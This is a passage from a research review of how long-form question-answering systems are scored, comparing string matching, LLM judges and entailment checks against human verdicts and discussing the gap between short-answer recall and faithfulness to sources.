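A thorough list of acceptable wordings lets string matching catch many of the correct answers it would otherwise miss. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the test with seven of the systems on CuratedTREC, a set of 444 older questions whose gold answers are regular expressions (patterns that cover several spellings and word orders). Pattern matching underestimated the human scores by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 points for exact match on NQ-open, though the comparison is loose because both the questions and the set of systems changed. Pattern matching also ranked the systems in the same order as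 people did, except that it swapped the two versions of InstructGPT.

The automatic judges corrected more failures. Of the 493 failures, BEM still rejected 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. All three still had difficulty with questions that had many possible answers, and they did little better than exact match when the gold answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous.

The judges also accepted wrong answers. People had marked 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers as wrong, and Kamalloo and colleagues classed 47 of these as unattributable, meaning they contained information that no source supported. Of those 47, InstructGPT as judge accepted 30, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. These errors are a serious weakness in a measure of faithfulness because they favour a system that invents plausible detail.

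### Wrong answers that match

A short gold answer can appear in a paragraph by chance. If the gold answer to a question about when the Eiffel Tower opened is "1889", the sentence "It opened in 1890, a year after the 1889 World's Fair" counts as a success even though it gives the wrong year. Raw substring matching is even riskier because it finds the gold answer "4" in "1924".

Matching the gold answer as a string produces both false positives and false negatives on HotpotQA's yes-or-no questions. Suppose a question asks whether two painters were both born in France, and the gold answer is "no". The wrong answer "Both were born in Paris, and there is no doubt about the dates" contains the word, while the correct answer "Only the first was born there" does not. Raw substring matching also finds "no" in "know", "north" and "another", so almost any paragraph would pass. It is safer to remove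 these questions or have a judge mark them.

Some HotpotQA questions ask which of two named things came first or is larger, so the gold answer is one of the names in the question. A long answer that mentions both names will contain the gold answer even if it picks the wrong one. This could help explain why T5, without any sources, scored higher on HotpotQA than on the easier Natural Questions in Su and colleagues' test, and why BART scored only slightly lower on HotpotQA. An evaluator can check for this by scoring each question as if it were an answer and setting aside those that contain the gold answer.

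A model may also name the gold answer in order to reject it. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested whether language models correct their mistakes after a follow-up message from the user. Its main scorer looked for a normalised whole-word match between the answer and a list of aliases. In an example from the paper, "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" counts as correct when the gold answer is Edward Hopper. The scorer also accepted an answer that was contained in an alias, so "Hopper" alone would also have counted.

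Rejected mentions had a large effect on the results for one model, Mistral-7B, which tends to repeat the user's suggestion inside a longer sentence, sometimes only to disagree with it. Tran took 139 TriviaQA questions that the model had got wrong twice and supplied the correct answer, either as a plain statement or as a retrieved note. Under the string rule, the model's rate of self-correction was 72% after the statement and 71% after the note. When a language model graded the full answers, the rates fell to 55% and 25%.

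The gap was smaller when the message contained a real retrieved sentence. The string rule gave 76% and the reading model 63% when that sentence included the answer, and 2% and 6% when it did not. The second case is closest to a retrieval system that misses the evidence, and there the string rule was slightly too strict.

The choice of scorer changed the result of one of the study's preregistered tests. Tran predicted that a follow-up message that supplied no answer would correct fewer than 15% of errors. Under the string rule, the highest rate for Llama-3-8B was 15 out of 160, or 9%. Tran then relabelled the answers using a language-model judge, with a second reading wherever the judge and the string rule disagreed. The count rose to 24 out of 160, exactly 15%, so the prediction failed under those labels. However, nine of the 24 answers had already been correct before the message.

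Tran had also preregistered an accuracy standard for the judge, which it did not meet, so the string rule remained the main scorer. After the experiment, two people independently labelled 300 answers for whether each endorsed the gold answer. They agreed on 253 of the 272 clear cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. This supports the idea that readers can make this decision reliably, but it does not measure how often the string rule agrees with them.

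Formatting also caused errors. Llama-3-8B often continued past its answer into the label that opens the next turn of the conversation. When the label was joined to the answer's last word, a whole-word rule could not find the answer. Cutting off the text where the label began changed between 9% and 19% of the verdicts on the model's answers after the follow-up message. Tran dropped another dataset, PopQA, because several models scored zero on it, which he attributed to the matcher and the output format. An evaluator who gets an implausibly low score should read some of the answers before drawing conclusions about the model.

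Long answers also make it easy to list several candidates. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) include a question about Barack Obama's daughters, with the gold answer "Malia and Sasha". Under them, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect because of the extra name. Token recall gives that answer full marks. Strict match rejects it, but only because the exact phrase "Malia and Sasha" is missing, and would also reject "Sasha and Malia". If the evaluator stored the two names separately and required both, the answer with Susan would pass.

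### Language models as judges of equivalence

A judge model can recognise paraphrases of the gold answer and cases where the long answer mentions it only to reject it. Current models do this much better than those of 2023, provided they are given the gold answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this method answer matching in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They used Scott's pi to measure agreement, which resembles Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the average of the two raters' rates of positive verdicts.

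On difficult mathematics problems, where software can check the answers, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a pi of 0.97 as a judge when it had the gold answer. DeepSeek-V3, which is several hundred times larger, reached 0.98 with the gold answer and 0.72 without it. A judge without the gold answer has to do something close to solving the problem, which is usually harder than comparing two answers.

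Chandak and colleagues also tested questions with answers in ordinary language. They removed the answer options from two hard exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and two people graded four models' responses. On the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that they kept, recent models acting as graders agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

This result depends on careful selection of questions. The researchers kept only questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a single correct answer, which cut the sets by more than half. Natural Questions has not been filtered this way, and such a filter would have removed the Navy question. The human graders also compared each response with the gold answer, so high agreement means that the model matches answers as people do. If the gold answer is wrong, the model and the human graders will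 make the same mistake.

Language-model judges also agree well with people on the two datasets that Su and colleagues used. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) compared five such judges with the majority verdict of three graduate students. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 on NQ-open and from 0.81 to 0.97 on HotpotQA, well above the values for strict match. They then combined two of the judges and used a third only when the first two disagreed. This raised kappa to 0.91–0.96 on NQ-open and 0.95–0.99 on HotpotQA, with fewer model calls than running three judges on every answer.

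Other studies have checked their judges on a smaller scale. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) inspected 100 verdicts on HotpotQA answers. Almost 99% of the answers the judge accepted were consistent with the gold answer, and it rejected no consistent answers. *MemLens* (2026), a test of memory in models that handle images and text, uses a judge because substring matching fails on its gold answers, which include counts, dates, prices, rankings and refusals. The judge's verdicts matched the consensus of three people on 93.6% of 484 answers (kappa 0.86).

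Judges make some errors that string rules do not. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 13 models as judges on 400 TriviaQA questions. Only the best three had a Scott's pi in the high 80s (100 is perfect), compared with 96 for people. Many of the models sometimes rejected an answer that was identical to a gold answer, and they tended to be lenient when unsure. In Kamalloo and colleagues' test, GPT-4 likewise rejected "Jermaine Jackson", which was the gold answer. An evaluator can catch such errors by running strict match alongside the judge and reading the answers on which they differ.

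The judge's verdict also depends on its instructions. Chandak and colleagues told their judge that a response must include everything in the gold answer but may be more specific and may add further correct answers. Under that rule, "black" would fail if the gold answer for Booth's hair were "jet-black". They did not test whether a model could fool the judge with vague answers or long lists of candidates, both of which are easy to produce in a paragraph. The instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* are stricter about extra names and add a third verdict, "not attempted", for refusals. That verdict is hard to apply. In 16% of the responses checked, the judge and a human annotator disagreed about whether the model had declined to answer.

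For languages with little training data, a language-model judge may be a worse choice than string matching. *LoraxBench* (2025), which covers 20 languages of Indonesia, counts an answer as correct if it contains the gold string. The paper acknowledges that this may be too strict and reports a judge's scores for comparison, but it also questions whether a language model can reliably judge answers in these languages.

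### Matching facts one at a time

A judge that reads a whole paragraph may still lose track of what it is supposed to find, particularly when there are many gold answers. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, break the decision into steps:

1. The program divides the reference and the generated text into separate facts and replaces pronouns with names, so that each fact makes sense alone.
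2. For each reference fact, it picks out the generated facts with the most similar wording.
3. A language model decides whether any of these, alone or together, entail the reference fact, meaning that the reference fact must be true if they are.
4. If none do, the program searches again for facts with a similar meaning, and the language model checks those.

Their example is a question about film directors who influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970. A generated answer calls Federico Fellini "Il Maestro", so a string-matching rule misses him. The answer also mentions a "Bergman Jr.", who is not Ingmar Bergman, and Jean-Luc Godard, but only as an influence on someone else. String matching would credit both names, but the entailment check should reject them because neither sentence supports what the reference says about the director.

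Ardestani and colleagues compared LongRecall with a verbatim search for each gold name. On QAMPARI, where a question has 13 answers on average, the verbatim search found 80% of the true matches, and 76% of the matches it reported were right. LongRecall, using Qwen-2.5-32B to make the entailment decisions, found 91% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported were right. On a harder selection of cases, the two figures were 31% and 24% for the verbatim search, and 70% and 84% for LongRecall.

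A single prompt listing all the reference and generated facts did poorly. With this prompt, Gemini-1.5-Flash found 92% of the true matches on the ordinary QAMPARI cases, but only 36% of the matches it reported were right. It often matched a reference fact to itself. When the stepwise procedure used the same model, 78% of the reported matches were right.

Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, produced the labels behind these percentages. Ardestani and colleagues chose it because it agreed well with their own majority verdicts on 80 sampled pairs from each of two datasets (kappa of 0.87 and 0.82). The entailment step also depends heavily on the model that performs it. In a manual check of 50 difficult cases per dataset, Gemini wrongly accepted a match in 28% of cases on every dataset, and Qwen in 6% to 14%.

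Short-answer recall usually has only one fact to find, so most of this machinery is unnecessary, but the entailment check is still useful. An evaluator can combine the question and the gold answer into a statement, such as "Charles Nungesser flew L'Oiseau Blanc", and ask a model whether the long answer entails it. An answer that denies that Nungesser was the pilot, or only names him in passing, would then fail. The evaluator has to correct the gold answer first, because a statement about "Charles Eugène" would require the model to infer who that was.

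## What the score can and cannot say about faithfulness

Even if an evaluator could always tell whether a long answer gives the gold short answer, the score would measure only how often a system states the one fact each question asks for. A paragraph might make ten statements, and its faithfulness depends on whether the sources support all of them.

### Four kinds of answer

For example, the question "Which river flows through Vienna?" has the gold answer "Danube". The system retrieves a passage stating that Vienna lies on the Danube, which rises in the Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea. The long answer may or may not contain "Danube", and the passage may or may not support its other statements.

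| Gold answer | Other statements | Example | Score | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Supported | Vienna lies on the Danube, which rises in the Black Forest | 1 | Yes |
| Present | Unsupported | Vienna lies on the Danube, which rises in the Swiss Alps | 1 | No |
| Absent | Supported | The river in Vienna rises in the Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea | 0 | Yes |
| Absent | Unsupported | Vienna lies on the Rhine, which rises in the Swiss Alps | 0 | No |

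The score is misleading for both the answer that puts the source of the Danube in the Swiss Alps and the one that never names the river. The second is unhelpful, but leaving out the name doesn't make it unfaithful.

Su and colleagues reproduce a system's answer to the MS MARCO question "where is cabo de hornos" that gets the location roughly right but invents much of the rest. It places the cape at the southern tip of "South America's Cape Horn Archipelago", then describes it as the largest island in the Pacific and the second-largest in the world, with more than two million inhabitants. The answer received a 1 for factual correctness, the lowest mark on a three-point scale. Another system's answer, which also puts the cape at the southern tip of South America, received a 3. MS MARCO has no gold short answer for this question, but if it had one such as "southern tip of South America", both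 answers would probably count as successes.

Short-answer recall can rank the less faithful of two systems higher. Suppose systems A and B each answer 100 questions. A gives the gold answer in 70 and makes at least one unsupported statement in 40. B gives the gold answer in 55 and makes at least one unsupported statement in 10.

| System | Answers with the gold answer | Answers with no unsupported statement | Answers with both qualities |
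|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 30 to 60 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 45 to 55 |

A scores 15 answers higher than B on short-answer recall, and B scores 30 higher on faithfulness. These totals don't show which system gives more answers with both qualities. If all 40 of A's flawed answers contain the gold answer, only 30 of its answers have both. If A's 30 answers without the gold answer are all flawed, 60 have both. To find out, an evaluator has to record both properties for each answer. Recall alone puts no limit on faithfulness, since a system that scores 70% could have an unsupported statement in every answer or in none.

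Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, examined how often answers that contain the gold answer also contain unsupported material. The study tested four families of language models on three datasets, including HotpotQA. A separate model counted a sentence as supported if it was backed by either the retrieved passages or the five closest documents that a search found in the training data (or, for two of the families, in a similar collection). This is more lenient than a test of faithfulness, which would count only the passages.

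Even so, much of the text had no support. ASQA is a set of ambiguous factual questions, each with several gold answers. When a response from Pythia 12B contained at least one gold answer, nearly half of its sentences were unsupported, and many of those used the right names in false or nonsensical claims. For Falcon 180B, the largest model in the study, about a quarter of the outputs that contained a gold answer were unsupported. The problem also appeared on HotpotQA, where Stolfo gave the models the documents needed to answer each question, so poor retrieval cannot explain it.

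Some of the unsupported sentences may have had a source in the training data that the search missed. Errors by the checking model are a less likely explanation, because human annotators agreed with the model on 82% of 100 sampled cases, and on 98% of the cases it had marked correct but unsupported.

The presence of a gold answer was still weak evidence of support. On ASQA, about 44% of Pythia 12B's sentences had support, and about 48% came from answers that contained a gold answer. Together with the figure of nearly half, this implies that slightly more than half of the sentences in those answers had support, compared with a little under 40% in the rest.

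### Length and retrieval quality

Longer answers have an advantage on short-answer recall, but each extra statement is another that could be unsupported. Suppose each statement has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. An answer with three statements is then fully supported 86% of the time (0.95³), and an answer with twelve only 54% (0.95¹²). A system that writes longer answers can therefore score higher on recall while becoming less faithful.

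Extra length also appears to lower the quality of individual statements. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a smaller share of the facts in longer responses was correct. They tested three explanations and concluded that this happens mainly because models gradually run out of facts they know reliably. A model that works from three short passages could run out of supported material in the same way, but that needs a separate test because their study concerns correctness, not faithfulness.

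The score also depends on the retriever, because an answer that faithfully repeats an error in the retrieved page scores zero. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) object in *FIDES* that standard question-answering benchmarks do not separate whether the retriever found good evidence from whether the model followed it. Giving every system the same passages removes differences in retrieval, but an answer that faithfully repeats an error in those passages still scores zero.

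### Memory and refusals

A model may give the gold answer because it learned that answer in training. Su and colleagues tested BART-large without passages, so its correct answers could not show faithfulness to a source. When a system does have a passage that contains the answer, a reader cannot tell from the text of a correct answer whether the model took the fact from the passage or remembered it from training.

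Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated questions whose passages contained enough information for an answer from those whose passages did not. They used a language model to sort the questions, and it was 93% accurate on 115 difficult cases that the researchers had labelled by hand. When the passages were insufficient, leading models of the time still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. Memory can explain only some of these answers, because models still gave many correct ones after the researchers removed the questions that they could answer without passages. Incomplete passages sometimes help a model to work out or guess the rest.

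Short-answer recall favours systems that use information from outside their sources. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four steps to answer, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. A system that answered only from those passages and declined the other questions would score at most about 45%. If it also answered 40% of the other questions correctly from memory, its score would rise to about 67%, but its faithfulness would fall.

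Instructions do not always stop a model from answering from memory. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) reports that base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, often gave the correct answer from memory even when told to decline if the documents did not contain it. Short-answer recall would count each of these answers as a success and each refusal that followed the instructions as a failure.

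Running the model again without the passages shows roughly how much it can answer from its training, but not where any particular answer came from. Even if the model can answer without the passage that Vienna is on the Danube, its original answer may still have come from the passage.

### Replacing the answer in the passage

An evaluator can separate reading from memory by rewriting the passage, as Fang and colleagues did. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, had already introduced an automatic way to do this. One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage says that the country declared war on Germany in 1917, and the edited one says Taiwan. A model that answers "Taiwan" has followed the passage, while one that answers "Germany" has probably relied on memory. The test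 has three steps:

1. Select questions that the model answers correctly with the original passage and whose gold answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place.
2. Replace every mention of the gold answer in the passage with another answer, usually of the same type.
3. Ask the question again and count how often the model gives the replacement, the original answer or something else.

Longpre and colleagues summarise the result as a memorisation ratio, *o* / (*o* + *s*), where *o* is the share of original answers and *s* the share of replacements. If a model gives the replacement 60 times, the original answer 20 times and something else 20 times, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%. The ratio excludes answers that are neither the original nor the replacement, so the evaluator should also report the share of replacements, which is 60% here.

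The generative models that Longpre and colleagues trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the replacement answer more than half the time. They gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and models trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. The memorisation ratio on questions from the training data, or with answers that appeared there, rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. But adding edited passages to the training data cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on development questions whose answers had appeared in training.

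Recent models follow an edited passage much more readily. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 PopQA questions. In a second version, the model first answered from memory and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In two further versions, with 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

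| Model | False sentence only | After first answering from memory | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

The instruction had a larger effect than the choice of model, so a replacement test is weak evidence about a system unless it uses the system's normal prompt.

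Some of this high agreement may come from questions the model could not answer from memory. Without the false sentence, the five models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the memorisation ratio is hard to interpret when the model may not know the original answer. But on the one-third of questions with the most popular subjects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell to 72%.

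Longer passages and smaller models give lower figures. Yu and colleagues used 8,000 Natural Questions examples with edited passages. With ordinary retrieval prompting, four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters gave the replacement answer in 67–75% of cases. Their decoding method, which strengthens the passage's influence on the words most in dispute, raised this to 82–88% for three of the models. Yu and colleagues warn that a model using this method can faithfully follow wrong evidence, so a high score on this test does not guarantee correct answers.

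Paragraph-length answers make the counting harder because a model may mention both the replacement and the original answer, for example by writing that the passage names Taiwan but the United States actually fought Germany. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that contradicted facts they had learned. In multiple-choice tests, only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. In longer writing tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse.

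It is therefore best to count four outcomes separately: responses that contain only the replacement, only the original answer, both, or neither. A human reader or a judge model needs to check the responses that contain both. A response that attributes Taiwan to the passage but endorses Germany reports the passage accurately. A strict test of faithfulness would still count its claim about Germany as unsupported by the passage, even though many users would prefer the correction.

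The replacement should also be plausible, because rejecting an obviously false claim is different from ignoring a credible source. Luo and colleagues' models were most likely to reject claims that were obviously false. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions that were in its training data or similar to those that were.

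Automatic editing does not work for every question. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, could edit 56.7% of about 175,000 examples from two datasets. Most failures occurred because their software did not recognise the answer as a named entity, and "jet-black", as the colour of Booth's hair, would fail for the same reason. Even successful edits could be odd. Replacing "Chicago" with "Amritsar" produced a man born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox.

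An unfamiliar replacement can also make the passage harder to use. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on documents in which some of the names were fictitious. Accuracy fell as the share of fictitious names rose to half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. The paper attributes the fall partly to unfamiliarity and partly to conflict between the document and what the model knows about the remaining real names. So a model that fails to give the replacement may not be answering from memory. Using a familiar replacement and checking whether the wrong answer is the original one both help identify the cause.

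A replacement test can show that the model took the requested fact from the passage. It checks only that fact, so everything else in an answer that correctly repeats "Taiwan" could still be made up.

### From factual questions to explanations

People often want long answers to "why" and "how" questions, which have no gold short answer. Using short-answer recall to judge a system on these questions assumes that a system faithful on factual questions will also be faithful in its explanations.

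A model that states a fact correctly in a short answer may fail to state it correctly in a long one. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, without giving them any passages to work from. They wrote 3,000 factual questions and asked them both one at a time and in 600 long queries, each combining five questions on the same topic.

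For nearly every model, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong in 73–78% of cases. Both were wrong more often than both were right, and much of this agreement could be due to chance. If a model gets 40% of the questions right in each format, the results will match on 52% of questions by chance, so a match rate of 75% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

All but the two smallest models were more accurate on the short questions than in the long answers. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Harder questions in the later positions could explain part of this fall. If accuracy also falls this way in ordinary paragraphs, which often begin with the requested fact, short-answer recall checks the statement most likely to be right.

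These long queries still asked for specific facts. To explain something, a model also has to choose which causes matter and connect them correctly, and it can invent a causal link between two supported facts. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that recall transfers to explanations, but they do not measure whether it does.

Some older evidence suggests that systems use their passages differently on the two kinds of question. When Krishna and colleagues gave their system random passages on the open-ended ELI5 questions, ROUGE-L hardly changed. When Su and colleagues did the same with RBG on the search queries of MS MARCO, ROUGE-L fell from 24.72 to 22.84, below the score of BART without any passages. The systems were different, so the type of question may not fully explain the contrast. Still, an evaluator should not assume that a system relies on its passages for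 explanations just because it does so for search queries.

### When recall and faithfulness move together

The best argument for the score is that recall and faithfulness can share a cause. A system that uses its passages well is more likely to find the gold answer and less likely to make up the rest of its response. Among systems that differ mainly in how well they use their passages, those with higher recall should therefore tend to be more faithful, even if the score is often wrong about individual answers.

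This argument works best when models know little without retrieval, as they did in 2022. In Su and colleagues' test, FiD was built on the same language model as BART-large. Even if FiD could have answered from memory every question that BART-large got right, those questions would account for only 24% of FiD's successes on Natural Questions and 40% on HotpotQA. Replacement tests in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) give more direct evidence. When the retriever usually found the answer, systems rarely fell back on memory, and FiD did so far less than RAG. FiD's high recall in Su and colleagues' test therefore probably came mostly from its passages.

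Stolfo's results also favour the score in some respects. The much larger Falcon models had more text in answers containing a gold answer than the smallest Pythia models did, and more of that text was supported. Stolfo also recalculated Pythia 12B's accuracy on ASQA, giving credit only to answers in which a minimum share of sentences had support. As that minimum rose, accuracy fell quickly for answers produced by random sampling but barely changed for those produced by beam search, which Su and colleagues used.

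Correct statements also tend to occur together. In the long answers that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues studied, the chance that the next fact was correct rose from 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row. The presence of the gold answer is therefore some evidence that the statements around it are correct. Part of this effect may reflect how well the model knows the topic, which is unrelated to faithfulness to a source.

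The argument is weaker for current models, which can answer many of these questions from memory. It is also weaker for systems that find the requested fact in different ways, such as RBG and FiD, because RBG's reader can raise recall without making the rest of the paragraph more faithful. RBG's answer to a question about the Dow Jones Industrial Average described it as the oldest of the Dow averages, although a retrieved passage described it as the second-oldest US market index. Su and colleagues suggest that the reader may have given one sentence a high evidence score, which reduced the influence of other sentences in the same document.

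## How well the score agrees with human judgements of correctness

Short-answer recall checks only whether a long answer gives the requested fact, so it should agree best with human judgements of correctness. If it agreed poorly even with those, it would be unlikely to track faithfulness. In the studies that looked for the gold answer inside a longer text, its correlation with human judgements is about 0.4 to 0.8 across individual answers and usually 0.9 or higher across system averages.

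### Individual answers and whole systems

Both figures can be true of the same matching program. Suppose a program misses 20% of correct answers, because they word the fact differently, and accepts 4% of wrong ones. If people would judge a share *h* of a system's answers correct, the system's expected score is:

score = 0.80 × *h* + 0.04 × (1 − *h*) = 0.04 + 0.76 × *h*

| System | Correct according to people | Expected score |
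|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 42.0% |
| B | 70% | 57.2% |
| C | 90% | 72.4% |

All three scores are too low, but they lie on a straight line. With enough questions to average out chance, the system-level correlation is therefore 1, even though the program often misjudges individual answers. For 1,000 answers from system B, the expected counts are:

| | Gold answer found | Gold answer not found |
|---|---|---|
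| People judge the answer correct | *a* = 560 | *b* = 140 |
| People judge the answer wrong | *c* = 12 | *d* = 288 |

When both the score and the human label are yes or no, the answer-level correlation is:

*r* = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)) ≈ 0.70

Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients both reduce to this formula for yes-or-no values, and so does the version of Kendall's that adjusts for ties.

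Averaging over many questions makes up for the program's errors only if the program makes them at the same rate for every system. Suppose a fourth system answers 75% of the questions correctly but paraphrases more, so that the program misses 30% of its correct answers. Its expected score is 53.5%, below system B's 57.2%, and adding more questions won't correct the order. Kamalloo and colleagues found something similar when they compared 12 systems. Zero-shot InstructGPT came last on whole-answer exact match, although people rated it among the best.

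The answer-level figure matters for picking out wrong answers with the score, and the system-level figure matters for comparing models.

### Questions with one expected answer

Researchers were comparing automatic scores with human judgements long before language models wrote paragraphs. In 1999, 25 groups entered question-answering systems in TREC-8, an evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. They submitted 41 sets of results on 198 questions, with up to five responses per question and at most 250 bytes (roughly 40 words) per response. NIST's assessors marked 37,927 responses. Breck, Burger and colleagues then tried to reproduce the assessors' verdicts with a program called Qaviar, described in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* (2000).

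Qaviar uses token recall with a cut-off. It drops common words such as "the", reduces the remaining words to their stems, and accepts a response if it contains a large enough share of the stems in the gold answer. For the question of who coined the term "El Niño", the gold answer is "Peruvian fishermen". The response "Fisherman: They called it El Niño" contains one of the two stems, so its recall is 1/2.

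Depending on the cut-off, Qaviar agreed with the assessors on 93% to 95% of responses. A program that rejected every response would have agreed with them on about 85%, because that share of the responses was wrong. The published counts imply an answer-level correlation of 0.80 if Qaviar requires every stem, and 0.78 if it accepts any recall above a quarter.

Qaviar ranked the 41 sets of results much as the assessors did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.920. If there were no ties, the two rankings disagreed on the order of about 33 of the 820 possible pairs. Rankings based on a single assessor had an average correlation of 0.956 with the official ranking, which used three assessors per question, so Qaviar matched the official ranking nearly as well as a single assessor did.

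However, the annotator who wrote Qaviar's gold answers had looked at the responses that the assessors accepted, so the gold answers probably included many of the wordings Qaviar had to score. An evaluator who takes gold answers from Natural Questions or HotpotQA doesn't have this advantage. Even so, Breck and colleagues attributed 38 of the 72 disagreements they examined to the program, and half of those 38 involved numeric expressions such as "10%" and "ten percent".

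Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, repeated the exercise with language models. They collected five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, after removing questions whose answers change over time or whose gold answers were unusable. For the four systems based on large language models, they counted an answer as a match if it contained any gold answer. For FiD, which gives short answers, they required the whole answer to match a gold answer exactly.

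The researchers marked the answers themselves. They double-marked 500 answers from each system on each dataset, and Cohen's kappa was at least 0.86. The table gives the results on Natural Questions, with answer-level correlations calculated from the study's precision and recall figures.

| System | Correct according to people (%) | Matches (%) | Answer-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 68.9 | 59.2 | 0.79 |
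| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 50.7 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 | 57.9 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8 | 61.8 | 0.65 |
| Bing Chat | 79.9 | 65.4 | 0.60 |

Over all 15,100 of these answers, the correlation is 0.69. Nearly all the errors were answers that people accepted but string matching missed. For example, it missed "September 8, 2010" when the gold answer was "8 September 2010". It missed about 20% of the answers that people accepted, but let through only about 4% of those that people rejected. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse as a judge, with a correlation of 0.63, partly because it handled Bing Chat's longer and unusually formatted answers badly. Current LLM judges are much better than GPT-3.5, so this comparison is of little use in deciding whether to use one today.

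Across the five systems, the correlation between the match rate and the human verdicts is 0.90 on Natural Questions and 0.999 on TriviaQA. String matching ranked the systems in the same order as people did on TriviaQA, although Wang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that none of their automatic methods did so. On Natural Questions, string matching got only one pair wrong. People put ChatGPT-3.5 ahead of FiD by 4.1 points, while string matching put FiD ahead by 1.3. FiD had learned the style of the gold answers from training questions, and string matching missed 15% of its correct answers, compared with 24% of ChatGPT-3.5's.

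A second table in the same study lists different human scores for Natural Questions, which would lower the system-level correlation from 0.90 to 0.57. Only the scores given above are consistent with the study's precision and recall figures, so 0.90 is more likely to be right.

Strict match did less well in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023). The study used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TopiOCQA, a dataset of questions asked in conversation. Four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) answered each question from retrieved passages, giving 1,200 answers. Two graduate students marked each answer correct or incorrect, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.76, and 961 of the answers were marked correct.

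| Method | Spearman correlation with human verdicts | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer exact match | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Strict match | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| BEM | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Token recall | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Token recall agreed with human judgements better than strict match did, but this may not hold for Su and colleagues' two datasets. Gold answers average 2.2 words in Natural Questions and 2.5 in HotpotQA, but 11 in TopiOCQA. A model is unlikely to repeat an 11-word answer exactly, so strict match will miss many correct answers in TopiOCQA, while token recall gives partial credit. The study does not report separate correlations for each dataset.

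Adlakha and colleagues also examined 448 correct answers that shared few words with the gold answer or added many others. In 61% of these cases, the model gave a more elaborate answer, for example by naming the Ars Nova Theater in a full sentence. Token recall largely avoids penalizing these answers. Another 11% were answers to open-ended questions such as "what was the watergate scandal?", which can be answered correctly in many ways. String rules cannot handle such answers well, and open-ended questions were also the most common type of failure for GPT-4 as a judge.

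All 1,200 answers came from cases in which the retriever had found the passage containing the answer, so the researchers could attribute errors to the model. When the retriever misses that passage, a model may refuse, guess or answer from memory. These cases matter for short-answer recall, but the study does not test how well strict match agrees with human judgement on them. The researchers also judged that a system-level correlation would not be statistically meaningful with only four models.

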